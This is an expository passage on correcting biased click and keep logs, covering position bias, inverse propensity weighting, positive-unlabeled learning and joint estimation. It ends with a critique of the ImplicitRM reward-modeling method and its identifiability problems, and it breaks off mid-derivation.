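If a result in fourth place is 0.3 times as likely to be seen as one in first place, a click on it should count 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, as much. This ratio can't be found by simply comparing the click rates of the results that normally appear in each place. If those rates were 5% for fourth place and 30% for first, the ratio would be 0.17 instead of 0.3, and clicks in fourth place would get too much weight.

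The experiment doesn't determine R, so it gives only relative propensities. These are enough to compare rankers, but estimating how many results people like requires absolute propensities.

### Finding past variation in position

Swapping results between positions makes the rankings worse for the users who see them. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, avoid this by using logs from several rankers that were already in use, for instance in a comparison that assigned users to rankers at random. If one ranker puts a result second and another puts it fifth, the random choice of ranker works like a swap between those positions.

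Suppose ranker F handled 8,000 searches and ranker G handled 2,000. Among the results that F would put second and G fifth, users clicked 1,600 in F's searches and 160 in G's. Dividing by the number of searches gives 0.20 and 0.08 clicks per search, so people examine the fifth position 0.4 times as often as the second. No query has to occur twice, because the developer can calculate where the other ranker would have put each result. The method requires both rankers to receive the same mix of queries, which may not hold if they ran one after the other and users or their interests changed in between.

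Agarwal and colleagues combined the evidence from all pairs of positions and compared the results with swap experiments. They collected about 53,000 queries from the full-text search engine of the preprint server arXiv over eleven weeks in 2018, half of them for the swap experiment. Their estimates mostly fell within the swap experiment's margin of error and were more precise. On Google Drive's search, the two rankers showed identical top-five lists for 75% of queries, which left much less variation to use. The estimates were still close to those from swaps, much closer than those from a method that estimates relevance and examination together.

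### Simulated clicks and a live search engine

Joachims and colleagues applied their estimate to a support vector machine that learns to score clicked results above the others. They weighted each click by one over its propensity. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model with equal weights, which they call the naive version.

The first experiment simulated clicks on a Yahoo dataset in which people had rated how well documents matched queries. Simulated users saw lists produced by a ranker trained on 1% of the ratings. They examined position k with probability 1/k and clicked every relevant document they examined and 10% of the irrelevant ones. About a third of the clicks were on irrelevant documents.

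As the number of clicks grew, the weighted model's performance approached that of a model trained on all the human ratings. The naive model hardly improved, because more clicks didn't remove the bias. With few clicks, however, the naive model was better, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks could dominate the weighted model's training. Capping the weights reduced this problem. The weighted model's advantage also grew as the simulated users made more mistakes, up to the point where 60% of clicks were on irrelevant documents.

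These simulations followed the position-based model and gave the learner the correct propensities. The harder test was on a live search engine for scientific articles. Joachims and colleagues swapped results for 7 days and estimated that users examined the least-viewed of the top 21 positions about 12% as often as the first. They then used 21 days of ordinary logs from a ranker with hand-set weights. They trained on 5,437 clicks from the first 16 days, chose the model's settings using 1,755 clicks from the other 5 days, and then retrained on all 21 days.

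They compared the rankers by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers into one list and checks whose results users click more.

| Weighted ranker compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Naive ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Excluding ties, the weighted ranker won 64% of the comparisons with the hand-set ranker and 61% of those with the naive one. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). This is good evidence that correcting for position helped real users, even with a crude model and a few thousand clicks. But it comes from one site, and a better ranking doesn't prove that the corrected clicks measured relevance accurately.

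Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *To Model or to Intervene*, compared methods of this kind with online methods, which vary the rankings while they learn. IPS could produce the best rankings when there was little bias or noise, but it could make results worse for users when there was a lot of noise. The online methods were more robust, but they require control over what users see.

### Users who trust the ranking

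Joachims and colleagues' result on mistaken clicks assumes that users make mistakes equally often at every position. In practice, people click poor results more often near the top because they trust the ranking, a pattern known as trust bias. Programmers can place similar trust in the order of generated code suggestions. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, reports that some participants believed the suggestions were ranked, with the top one closest to what they wanted.

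Consider these illustrative figures for two positions:

| | First | Fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of examining the result | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of clicking a relevant result after examining it | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of clicking an irrelevant result after examining it | 40% | 10% |
| Overall click rate for a relevant result | 90% | 40% |
| Overall click rate for an irrelevant result | 40% | 5% |

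A click in fifth place would have to count 2.25 times as much as a click in first place to treat relevant results equally, but 8 times as much to treat irrelevant results equally, so no single weight can do both. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, modelled mistakes that vary with position and found it difficult to handle them with IPS alone. They added a correction based on Bayes' rule, and their method significantly outperformed existing ones on three sets of personal search data.

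*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) contains a proof that no IPS weighting can remove trust bias in general, along with a correction that can. It writes the chance of a click at position k as

P(click) = α_k · rel + β_k,

where β_k is the click rate for irrelevant results and α_k is how much relevance adds to it. In the example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4 for the first position, and they are 0.35 and 0.05 for the fifth. The correction scores each displayed result as (c − β_k)/α_k, where c is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The average score is then 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one at either position. This is called an affine correction because it subtracts a constant as well as rescaling.

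The correction gives up one of the main advantages of IPS, which is being able to ignore unclicked results. An unclicked result in first place now scores −0.8, so the developer must know which results users could see but did not click. The developer also has to estimate two numbers for each position, and the ratio of click rates from a swap experiment isn't enough to determine both.

### Results below the cut-off

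Many products show only a few results, so a relevant item below the cut-off cannot be clicked. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) solves this for systems that vary what they display. Its method takes the chance that a user examines an item and averages it over all the rankings the system might have shown, including those that left the item out.

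Suppose a relevant result appears in fifth place in 10% of searches and is off the page in the rest, and users examine fifth place 20% of the time. Ordinary IPS divides each click by 0.2, so the result counts on average as 0.1 × 0.2/0.2 = 0.1 of a relevant result. The corrected propensity is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so each click counts 50 times and the average is the correct value of 1.

In their simulations, Oosterhuis and de Rijke filled the last visible place with a random choice from the remaining documents and left the places above it unchanged. With this change, training on clicks from five visible results worked as well as training on clicks from the full ranking. On a Microsoft dataset with about 125 documents per query, ordinary IPS needed more than 50 visible results to match the best performance on the top five.

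Dividing by exposure gives clicks on rarely shown documents very large weights. With five visible places and 125 documents, a document outside the top four has a 1 in 121 chance of appearing. Users in the simulation examined the fifth place 20% of the time, so a click there counted 605 times. The main comparison used 100 million simulated clicks, far more than most products could collect for a similar number of queries.

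This correction can't work if the system always shows the same results. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) instead adapts a two-stage method that the economist James Heckman developed for problems such as estimating wages from data on employed people only. The method first models which items the system showed, then uses that model to correct the prediction of clicks. In the paper's experiments, it was more robust to noise than methods that correct only for position. It doesn't require random display, but it relies on assumptions about how the choice of items relates to what people would click.

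### Pairs of clicked and unclicked results

The proof for IPS covers measuring a ranker's loss, but training the ranker adds another problem. A result's position changes in jumps, so training algorithms usually replace it with a smooth penalty for each pair of results in the wrong order. These algorithms compare clicked results with unclicked ones, which brings back the assumption that unclicked results are irrelevant. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) shows that IPS then trains the ranker to put relevant results that people saw above relevant results they missed.

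Their remedy, propensity ratio scoring, weights each pair by

(propensity of the unclicked result) / (propensity of the clicked result).

Suppose a user clicked the fourth result, which had a 25% chance of being examined. IPS gives a weight of 4 to every pair that includes this result. Propensity ratio scoring also gives a weight of 4 when the other result is an unclicked top result that the user certainly saw, but only 0.4 when it is an unclicked tenth result that had a 10% chance of being examined. The weight is lower because the user probably missed the tenth result, so the lack of a click is weaker evidence that it is irrelevant.

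The correction is approximate. The ideal weight would use the chance that the user examined the result given that they didn't click it, which is lower than the chance that users examine its position. If users examine a position half the time and half of the results there are relevant, the chance that a user examined an unclicked result is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Wang and colleagues accept this error because calculating the exact chance would require knowing how relevant each result is.

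Wang and colleagues tested the method on Gmail's search, using hundreds of millions of queries from June and July 2020. With a linear model, IPS gave a 0.11% improvement over no correction, and propensity ratio scoring gave 0.39%. With neural networks, the two methods gave improvements of 3.91% and 4.11% over the same uncorrected linear model, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of weights. They note that a gain of about 0.2% is considered substantial in a large commercial search system. However, their measure weights clicks by estimated propensities, so it would share any error in the position-based model.

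### Position for generated outputs

In image generators that show several candidates in a grid, the equivalent of position is the cell where a candidate appears. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) uses a language model's judgments of products to estimate this bias in the product grid of the travel site Viator. Users were most likely to examine the top-left item, and the drop from the first column to the second was much steeper than from the third to the fourth. In the second row, the fourth item got about 10% more attention than the third, and in the third row the difference between left and right nearly disappeared. A single curve from first place to last would miss these patterns, so a developer has to measure each cell separately.

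Measuring exposure may be easier for a grid of four images than for search results. If the generator arranges the images without regard to quality, every image has the same chance of landing in each cell, so the ordinary log already contains a swap experiment. If users upscale 10% of top-left images and 8% of bottom-right ones, the bottom-right cell's propensity relative to the top-left is 0.8. Random placement also makes portraits and diagrams equally likely to appear in the cells users look at most, so position can't explain why people keep one more than the other. However, the position-based model doesn't account for users who like two images but upscale only one.

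*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a coding tool that shows programmers two completions from different models, one above the other in random order. Programmers accept one with a keyboard shortcut or keep typing. They were less likely to accept completions that took longer to appear, so delay is also part of the propensity. A developer who ignores it may conclude that people prefer a faster model's code.

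The order in which a chatbot regenerates answers is harder to treat as a position. When a user asks for another answer, the log records the request, so the developer knows more about exposure than a search engine's operator does. But people usually ask again because they disliked the first answer, so second answers go disproportionately to difficult prompts and demanding users. A lower keeping rate for second answers therefore doesn't show that people examine them less. The position-based model fails here because the chance of seeing one answer depends on how much the person liked the previous one.

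All these measurements concern whether people see an output. If people in the running example looked at every image, swapping the images' positions would show equal exposure, and dividing by it would still wrongly rank portraits above diagrams. Correct estimates require the full propensities, which include how often people have a use for an image they like. A developer can't randomize that the way they can randomize an image's position, because they don't control whether someone needs a new profile picture.

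## The view that preference and propensity can be learned together

Not every company can run swap experiments, and these experiments measure only exposure. Some researchers therefore estimate the propensities from the same log they use to learn preferences. They train one model to estimate the chance that people like an output, ŷ(x), and another to estimate the propensity, ê(x). They adjust both models until ŷ(x) · ê(x) matches how often people keep each kind of output.

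### Selected at random

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker assumption than SCAR, called selected at random (SAR). Under SAR, the propensity can vary from item to item, but only with features that the log records. For example, portraits and diagrams can have different propensities as long as the log records which is which. SAR fails if people keep the diagrams they love more often than those they merely like, and no recorded feature distinguishes the two.

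Bekker and colleagues give the example of medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor. Whether a patient goes depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the patient's social and economic circumstances. SCAR is false here, but SAR could hold if the records included those details.

If the propensities are known, SAR is enough to train a classifier. A kept item with propensity e stands for 1/e liked items, of which 1/e − 1 are unkept. Bekker and colleagues count each kept item as 1/e liked examples and 1 − 1/e disliked ones, and each unkept item as one disliked example. The 1 − 1/e is negative, which cancels the liked items wrongly counted as disliked among the unkept ones. In the running example, the 60 kept diagrams count as 300 liked examples and −240 disliked ones. Adding the 440 unkept diagrams gives 200 disliked examples, so both totals are right.

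### Guessing which unkept items people liked

When the propensities are unknown, Bekker and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing information and refitting models to the guesses:

1. Train a first preference model as if people disliked everything they did not keep, and use its predictions to fit a first propensity model.
2. For each unkept item, estimate the chance that a person liked it: w(x) = ŷ(x)(1 − ê(x)) / (1 − ŷ(x)ê(x)).
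3. Refit the preference model. Each kept item counts as liked, and each unkept item appears twice, as liked with weight w(x) and as disliked with weight 1 − w(x).
4. Refit the propensity model to predict which items people kept. Each unkept item has weight w(x), because the propensity concerns only liked items.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the fit to the log and the propensity estimates stop changing.

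The numerator in step 2 is the probability that a person likes an item but doesn't keep it, and the denominator is the probability that they don't keep it, whatever the reason. If the propensity is the same for every item, this fraction is Elkan and Noto's formula for reusing unkept items.

Suppose the current estimates for diagrams are that people like 50% of them and keep 20% of those they like. Then w, the probability that an unkept diagram was liked, is 0.5 × 0.8/0.9, or 44%. That gives an estimated 196 liked diagrams among the 440 unkept ones, and 256 in total with the 60 that were kept. The new estimates are 256/500 = 51% for liking and 60/256 = 23% for the propensity. Their product is 12%, which already matches the keeping rate in the log, so further rounds don't change the estimates, even though the true values are 60% and 20%.

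### Restricting what the propensity depends on

The method stopped at the wrong values because nothing limited how it could divide the 12%. Bekker and colleagues acknowledge that learning is impossible if any item can have any propensity, so they require the propensity to depend on fewer features than the preference does. In their simplest version, it depends only on a chosen subset of the features, which they call the propensity attributes.

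For example, suppose the propensity depends only on whether an image is a portrait or a diagram, while liking also depends on how well the model made it:

| | Generated | Liked | Kept | Keeping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit portraits | 150 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Other portraits | 350 | 50 | 25 | 7% |
| Clear diagrams | 250 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Cluttered diagrams | 250 | 50 | 10 | 4% |

The totals are the same as before. Propensity is constant within each type of image, so SCAR holds and a developer can apply SCAR methods separately to portraits and diagrams. If the developer also assumes each type includes a group of images that everyone likes, the highest keeping rate in each type is its propensity. Dividing the number of kept portraits by 50% and the number of kept diagrams by 20% gives the correct totals of 200 liked portraits and 300 liked diagrams.

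This shows that learning under SAR is possible in principle, but splitting the data works badly with many propensity attributes and not at all with continuous ones. EM instead fits the two models to all the data at once. Bekker and colleagues argue that smooth models can then compensate when a few types of item contain no group that everyone likes. They expect EM to work best when the classes are easy to separate. Otherwise, they advise retraining the classifier afterwards with the weights of 1/e and 1 − 1/e.

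They tested EM on eight datasets, including text, images and medical records. They added four artificial yes-or-no features to each dataset, and these features determined the propensities, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. EM was given the list of these features. It ranked significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR and than treating every unlabeled item as negative. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than treating unlabeled items as negative. These methods predicted about the right number of positives but placed some in the wrong part of the data, which caused false positives as well as false negatives.

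The propensity estimates had a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset except one about mushrooms. That threshold is easy to meet, because a constant guess of 0.5 would also meet it when all the propensities are between 0.2 and 0.8. Many of the errors were close to zero, which is more persuasive. However, the experiments supplied the information about which features affect keeping, and a developer with a real log would have to know this.

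### Dual learning for search results

In search, the obvious propensity attribute is the result's position. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, point out that estimating relevance and estimating examination are symmetric problems. A click requires both relevance and examination, so clicks can be corrected for known examination probabilities to estimate relevance, or for known relevance to estimate examination probabilities.

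Their dual learning algorithm does both at once. The ranker receives features of the query and document. The propensity model receives only the position and consists of one adjustable number for each position. In each round, the algorithm takes a batch of searches and weights every click in two ways:

- To train the ranker, it multiplies the click's weight by ê(1)/ê(k), the estimated chance of examining the first position relative to the clicked one.
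- To train the propensity model, it multiplies the click's weight by the estimated relevance of the first result relative to the clicked one.

Suppose users click the first result in 30% of searches and the fourth in 9%. If the ranker estimates that first results are on average twice as relevant as fourth ones, each click in fourth place counts twice when the algorithm trains the propensity model. The estimated ratio of fourth-place to first-place examination is then 18% to 30%, or 0.6. If the ranker wrongly estimated that the two results were equally relevant, the ratio would be 0.3, and in the next round the ranker would give clicks in fourth place twice the weight they should have. Improvements in either the ranker or the propensity model help the other, but errors carry over too.

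Ai and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the best ranker and propensity model if the loss for each has a single optimum. This condition holds for their propensity model but not, in general, for the deep neural network they used as a ranker.

Ai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the Yahoo dataset with simulated clicks. They measured ranking quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for putting the best results at the top. For the top ten results, dual learning scored 0.729, correction with propensities from random shuffling scored 0.725, and training without correction scored 0.704. Training on human ratings scored 0.740. The shuffling experiment had used the same simulated users as the training data. When Ai and colleagues changed how strongly users favoured the top positions, the propensities measured by shuffling were out of date. If the bias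 had become weaker, correcting with them was worse than not correcting at all. Dual learning estimated the new propensities from the new clicks and kept its advantage.

They also trained rankers on 3.3 million search sessions from a commercial search engine and had professional assessors judge the results for 100 queries. Dual learning did best, scoring 0.433 for the top result, compared with 0.357 for raw clicks and 0.363 for the better of two click models, which estimate relevance before any ranker is trained. For the top ten results, its lead over the better click model was much smaller, at 0.421 to 0.419. The company did not let them shuffle results for real users, so they could not check the propensities against an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues could do so on Google Drive, where a different joint method gave estimates much further from the results of their swap experiment than their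 own method did.

### Two-tower models

The two-tower click model divides the inputs in the same way within a single neural network. One part, or tower, receives the query and the result and produces a preference score r. The other receives the position, and perhaps other circumstances such as the type of device, and produces a score b for how likely users are to notice the result. A common version adds the two:

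P(click) = σ(r + b).

Other versions turn each score into a probability and multiply the probabilities, as in the product formula. The developer trains both towers together to predict which results users clicked, then discards the propensity tower and ranks new results by r alone. Unlike dual learning, this requires no weights, and the separation comes from the inputs each tower receives.

For an image generator, the propensity tower could receive the image's position in the grid and how long the user waited for it. The preference tower would then absorb the difference in keeping rates between portraits and diagrams, and would rank portraits first. To correct this, the developer would have to give the propensity tower the type of image as well. But the preference tower can also detect the type from the image itself, so training the network to predict clicks would not clearly favor assigning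 the difference to either tower.

### ImplicitRM's four groups

ImplicitRM applies joint estimation to language models. It is the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* by Wang and colleagues, who use copying a response as their main example of feedback. They describe each response by whether the user likes it and whether the user is disposed to act. The user copies it only if both are true. This gives four groups, shown here with the shares that the true values in the running example imply for unkept images:

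| Group | Liked | Disposed to act | Record | Unkept portraits | Unkept diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Kept | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Unkept | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Unkept | 25% | 54.5% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Unkept | 37.5% | 36.4% |

A negative and active user would have copied a good answer but did not copy this one, perhaps because it left Earth out of a list of planets. A positive and passive user might have appreciated some advice about stress but closed the conversation without copying it.

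Every kept response belongs to the positive and active group. For an unkept response, ImplicitRM calculates the chance of each other group from its current estimates:

- negative and active: (1 − ŷ)ê / (1 − ŷê)
- positive and passive: ŷ(1 − ê) / (1 − ŷê)
- negative and passive: (1 − ŷ)(1 − ê) / (1 − ŷê)

The published formulas also include a small constant that keeps the bottom line above zero. These chances are called posterior weights because they combine the estimates with the fact that the user did not copy the response. Writing them as φ with the group's initials, the two losses for one response are

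Preference loss = −(φ_PA + φ_PP) log ŷ − (φ_NA + φ_NP) log(1 − ŷ)

Propensity loss = −(φ_PA + φ_NA) log ê − (φ_PP + φ_NP) log(1 − ê).

In the preference loss, a response counts as liked to the extent that it belongs to either positive group. In the propensity loss, the user counts as inclined to act to the extent that the response belongs to either active group.

### Training ImplicitRM

A language model whose own parameters stay fixed reads the prompt and response and turns them into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks receive this list. One estimates liking and later serves as the reward model, and the other estimates the propensity. Each training step has four parts:

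1. Compute ŷ and ê for a batch of responses.
2. Calculate the posterior weights from them.
3. Hold the weights fixed, which programmers call stopping the gradient, and compute the two losses.
4. Adjust each network slightly to reduce its own loss.

Part 3 matters because the weights depend on ŷ. Bekker and colleagues warn against minimising this kind of loss directly. A model that predicted people like everything would make every weight for "liked" equal to 1, so its loss would be zero. Holding the weights fixed stops the network from lowering its loss by changing them.

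ImplicitRM is close to the EM method, despite its four groups. The combined weight for "liked" on an unkept response is the same w(x) as in EM. The propensity losses also have the same effect, although EM leaves out items to the extent that people probably disliked them, while ImplicitRM counts some of these as active. Take an unkept diagram with ŷ = 0.6 and ê = 0.2. In EM, the propensity model's error is 0.2, because the person did not keep the diagram, and this error is weighted by 0.545, so the downward push is 0.109. In ImplicitRM, the target is the chance that the user was active, 0.091, so the push is 0.2 − 0.091, which is also 0.109. Apart from the small constant, one ImplicitRM update is the same as one small EM step, and both make the product ŷ · ê fit the log better.

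The important difference is that Bekker and colleagues give the propensity model fewer features than the preference model, whereas ImplicitRM gives both networks the same full description of the prompt and response. Sceptics say that the log can't be used to separate the two factors when both networks have the same inputs.

### What the unbiasedness theorem requires

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss they would compute if they knew what every user liked. The proof averages the weights over kept and unkept responses. In the running example, people keep 12% of diagrams, and each of these gets a weight of 1 for "liked". Each of the 88% they leave gets a weight of 0.545. The average weight is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.545 = 0.6, which is the true chance that people like a diagram.

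The theorem requires the weights to equal the true posterior probabilities, but in training, the method computes them from the estimates it is still learning. If ImplicitRM estimated that people like 20% of diagrams and keep 60% of those, the weight for unkept diagrams would be 9.1%, and the average would be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.091 = 0.2. This matches the original estimate, so training on this loss would leave the wrong estimate in place. The theorem shows that correct weights lead to a correct loss, but not that training finds the correct weights.

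The derivation of the losses adds two conditions. People must copy only what they like, and, for a given prompt and response, whether a user is disposed to act must not depend on whether they like the response. The second condition plays the role of SAR. It fails if some users both like a certain style of answer and copy more often than others, because the networks don't know who the user is.

### Results on three datasets

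Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with explicit ratings. HelpSteer contains about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people rated responses to about 64,000 prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF contains over 30,000 dialogues, with responses rated by the severity of any harm in them. Wang and colleagues split the ratings at the median to label responses as liked or not, then simulated a log that hid most of this information.

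They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average label and 1 for a model that predicts every label exactly.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating unkept responses as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
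| Non-negative PU learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix, a method for wrong labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| LaGAM, another PU method | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset, but on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, non-negative PU learning gave most of the same improvement over treating unkept responses as disliked. ImplicitRM had the lowest mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and label, only on PKU-SafeRLHF. Non-negative PU learning had a lower error on HelpSteer (0.269 against 0.292), and SelectMix had a lower error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The comparison omits Bekker and colleagues' EM method, so it doesn't show whether anything beyond EM contributed to the results.

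The default language model in these tests had already been trained as a reward model, so its description of a response may have made liked and disliked responses easier to separate. But the improvement did not depend on that training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM also raised R² from 0.422 to 0.689 with LLaMA2-7B and from 0.613 to 0.806 with Qwen3-32B.

### A simulated log with equal propensities

The case for ImplicitRM is that people copy some kinds of response more readily than others, such as factual answers more than conversation. The paper's simulated logs do not contain this pattern. According to its appendix, simulated users act on every liked response and on each disliked one with probability 0.5. Actions on disliked responses leave no record, so the second probability does not affect the log. Wang and colleagues then randomly hide or restore liked responses until a chosen share remains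 in the record. An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026), describes the same procedure.

On that description, every liked response has the same propensity whatever its content, so chance alone decides which ones are kept. This is the SCAR assumption, which Wang and colleagues say limits ordinary PU learning on this kind of data. The experiments therefore can't show that ImplicitRM handles varying propensities, and violations of SCAR can't explain why it beat the PU methods. Its advantage might come from more accurate estimates of how many liked responses were missing, or from better tuning.

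The experiments do show that the method works well when many liked responses are missing from the record at random. As the share of liked responses in the record rose from 10% to 90%, its R² advantage on UltraFeedback over treating unkept responses as disliked fell from about 0.65 to 0.10. A simulation could test the central claim by recording half of the liked factual answers but only a tenth of the liked conversational ones, then checking whether the reward model still compares the two fairly.

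Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In one variant, they set the positive and passive weight to zero, so that no unkept response could count as liked, and in the other they froze the propensity network. Both variants did worse than the full method, with R² of 0.22 and 0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.39 and 0.45 on UltraFeedback, and 0.65 and 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's text and table differ on which score belongs to which variant.

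They take the drop in performance after freezing the network as evidence that propensities vary between responses. But a network frozen at its starting values would also misestimate the average propensity, which could lower performance even if every liked response had the same propensity.

The other variant sets the positive and passive weight to zero, so the remaining weights for an unkept response add up to 1 and all count it as disliked. Its preference loss is therefore the same as that of the baseline that treats unkept responses as disliked, and the two should score about the same. Instead, both variants beat that baseline by between 0.09 and 0.30. Some difference other than the loss, such as tuning or when training stopped, must explain this gap, and it may also explain part of the full method's lead.

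### Using the reward models to train language models

Wang and colleagues then used reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the trained models' responses to harmful requests were safe. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, as the share of responses judged safe:

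| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating unkept responses as disliked | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

ImplicitRM also came first on all three tests with the smaller Qwen3-4B, scoring 98.2%, 98.7% and 89.7%. These results are useful evidence that a more accurate reward model leads to better training. But the reward models learned from the same kind of simulated log, and "liked" meant that annotators had rated the response as less harmful, whereas a user who asks for something harmful may well copy the harmful answer. The judge also counted any refusal as safe, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

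### When feedback includes dislikes

Like ImplicitRM, *Counterfactual Implicit Feedback Modeling*, a paper on recommender systems, addresses two problems together. It treats a missing click as ambiguous and allows for popular items getting more clicks because systems recommend them more often. In March 2026, Wang, Pan and colleagues proposed a related method for language models in *CausalRM*, using different data. Their method learns reward models from feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes, and assumes that this feedback can be wrong and that people give it more often on responses they feel strongly about.

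CausalRM corrects for wrong feedback by modelling how the errors arise. To illustrate, suppose that, among the responses people rate, they mistakenly downvote 10% of those they like and upvote 20% of those they dislike. If 55% of ratings are upvotes, people liked half of the rated responses, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. CausalRM corrects for uneven feedback by weighting each response by its propensity, which here means the chance that a user gives any feedback on it, good or bad.

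That definition makes the problem easier. If users rate 10% of striking responses and 2% of ordinary ones, a developer can see both rates in the log, because it records downvotes as well as upvotes. The developer can then count each rated ordinary response, liked or disliked, as 50 ordinary responses. In a record of kept outputs, a disliked response never appears, and the developer can't tell how often people keep what they like without first knowing what they like. CausalRM's weighting therefore suits a product with thumbs up and down, but it can't replace the missing dislikes in a log that records only what people copied.

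## The view that the log alone cannot separate liking from keeping

The joint methods estimate how often people like an output and how often they keep the outputs they like, but the log contains only the product of these two rates. If both rates can vary freely for every kind of output, a model can fit the log perfectly and still rank the outputs in the wrong order. Sceptics therefore say that a developer must add either an assumption about what affects keeping or evidence from outside the log.

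### Two explanations for the same log

In the running example, an alternative explanation fits the log exactly as well as the true one:

| | Portraits | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| True share liked | 40% | 60% |
| True propensity | 50% | 20% |
| Alternative share liked | 50% | 30% |
| Alternative propensity | 40% | 40% |
| Kept out of 500, either way | 100 | 60 |

People prefer diagrams in the true explanation and portraits in the alternative. Statistical methods compare explanations by how probable they make the data. For diagrams, the logarithm of that probability is

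60 · log(ŷê) + 440 · log(1 − ŷê).

The log depends only on the product ŷê, which is 0.12 in both explanations, so no amount of this kind of data favours either one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same distribution of observed data, so how often people like diagrams is not identifiable from this log. Choosing the simpler explanation would select the wrong one, because the false explanation needs only one propensity and the true one needs two.

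A developer can use the log to work out what else they need to know to tell which kind of image people prefer. People keep portraits 20/12, or about 1.67, times as often as diagrams. They therefore prefer portraits if a liked portrait is less than 1.67 times as likely to enter the record as a liked diagram, and diagrams if it is more. The true figure is 2.5, but the developer cannot tell from the log whether it is above or below 1.67.

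### Exchanging ImplicitRM's two outputs

ImplicitRM's equations are symmetric in its estimate of liking, ŷ, and its estimate of the propensity, ê. For an unkept response, swapping the two exchanges the weight for the positive and passive group, ŷ(1 − ê)/(1 − ŷê), with the weight for the negative and active group. The weight for the negative and passive group stays the same, as does the weight of 1 for a kept response. The small constant in the published formulas enters every weight in the same way, so it doesn't break the symmetry. The preference and propensity losses also exchange values, so their sum stays the same.

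For diagrams, the true values are 0.6 for ŷ and 0.2 for ê, which give average losses of 0.67 for preference and 0.50 for propensity. Exchanging the two values also exchanges the losses. The wrong solution therefore has the lower preference loss here, so the developer can't pick the right one by choosing the lower loss. Exchanging the outputs for both types of image gives estimated liking rates of 50% for portraits and 20% for diagrams, which reverses the true order.

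The architecture doesn't distinguish the outputs either. Wang and colleagues give both networks the same input and the same layers, so they differ only in their random starting values. If both started with identical estimates and learned in the same way, they would receive identical updates and settle at the square root of the keeping rate, which is 45% for portraits and 35% for diagrams. These estimates rank portraits above diagrams, as the keeping rates do. That ranking is wrong here, but ranking by keeping rate would be right in the paper's simulated logs, where every liked response had the same propensity. This may help explain the good results there.

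The paper's unbiasedness theorem doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it takes correct weights for granted.

### Results that appear in more than one position

Defenders of joint estimation can reply that real logs have more structure than two keeping rates. A search engine, for example, often shows the same result in different positions. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example with four results and two rankings, which shows both how this helps and where it stops helping:

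| Position | First ranking | Click rate | Second ranking | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

Suppose users always examine the first position, so A is relevant to 90% of them and B to 80%. Both results get 0.8 times as many clicks in second place as in first, so users examine second place 80% of the time. The same comparison for C and D shows that users examine third place four times as often as fourth, and that C is relevant twice as often as D. But no result appears in both the top two positions and the bottom two, so C could be relevant to everyone, with users examining third place 40% of the time, or relevant to half of them, with users examining it 80% of the time. C is the best of the four results in the first case and worse than A and B in the second.

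Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, turn this observation into a general test. Draw a point for each position, and join two positions with a line if at least one result appears in both. The example gives this graph:

1 — 2  3 — 4

Chen and colleagues prove that a developer with unlimited data can recover relevance, up to a common scale, exactly when the lines connect all the positions. Suppose two models predict the same click rates. One has relevance r and examination probabilities p, and the other has r′ and p′. For a result that appears in positions s and t,

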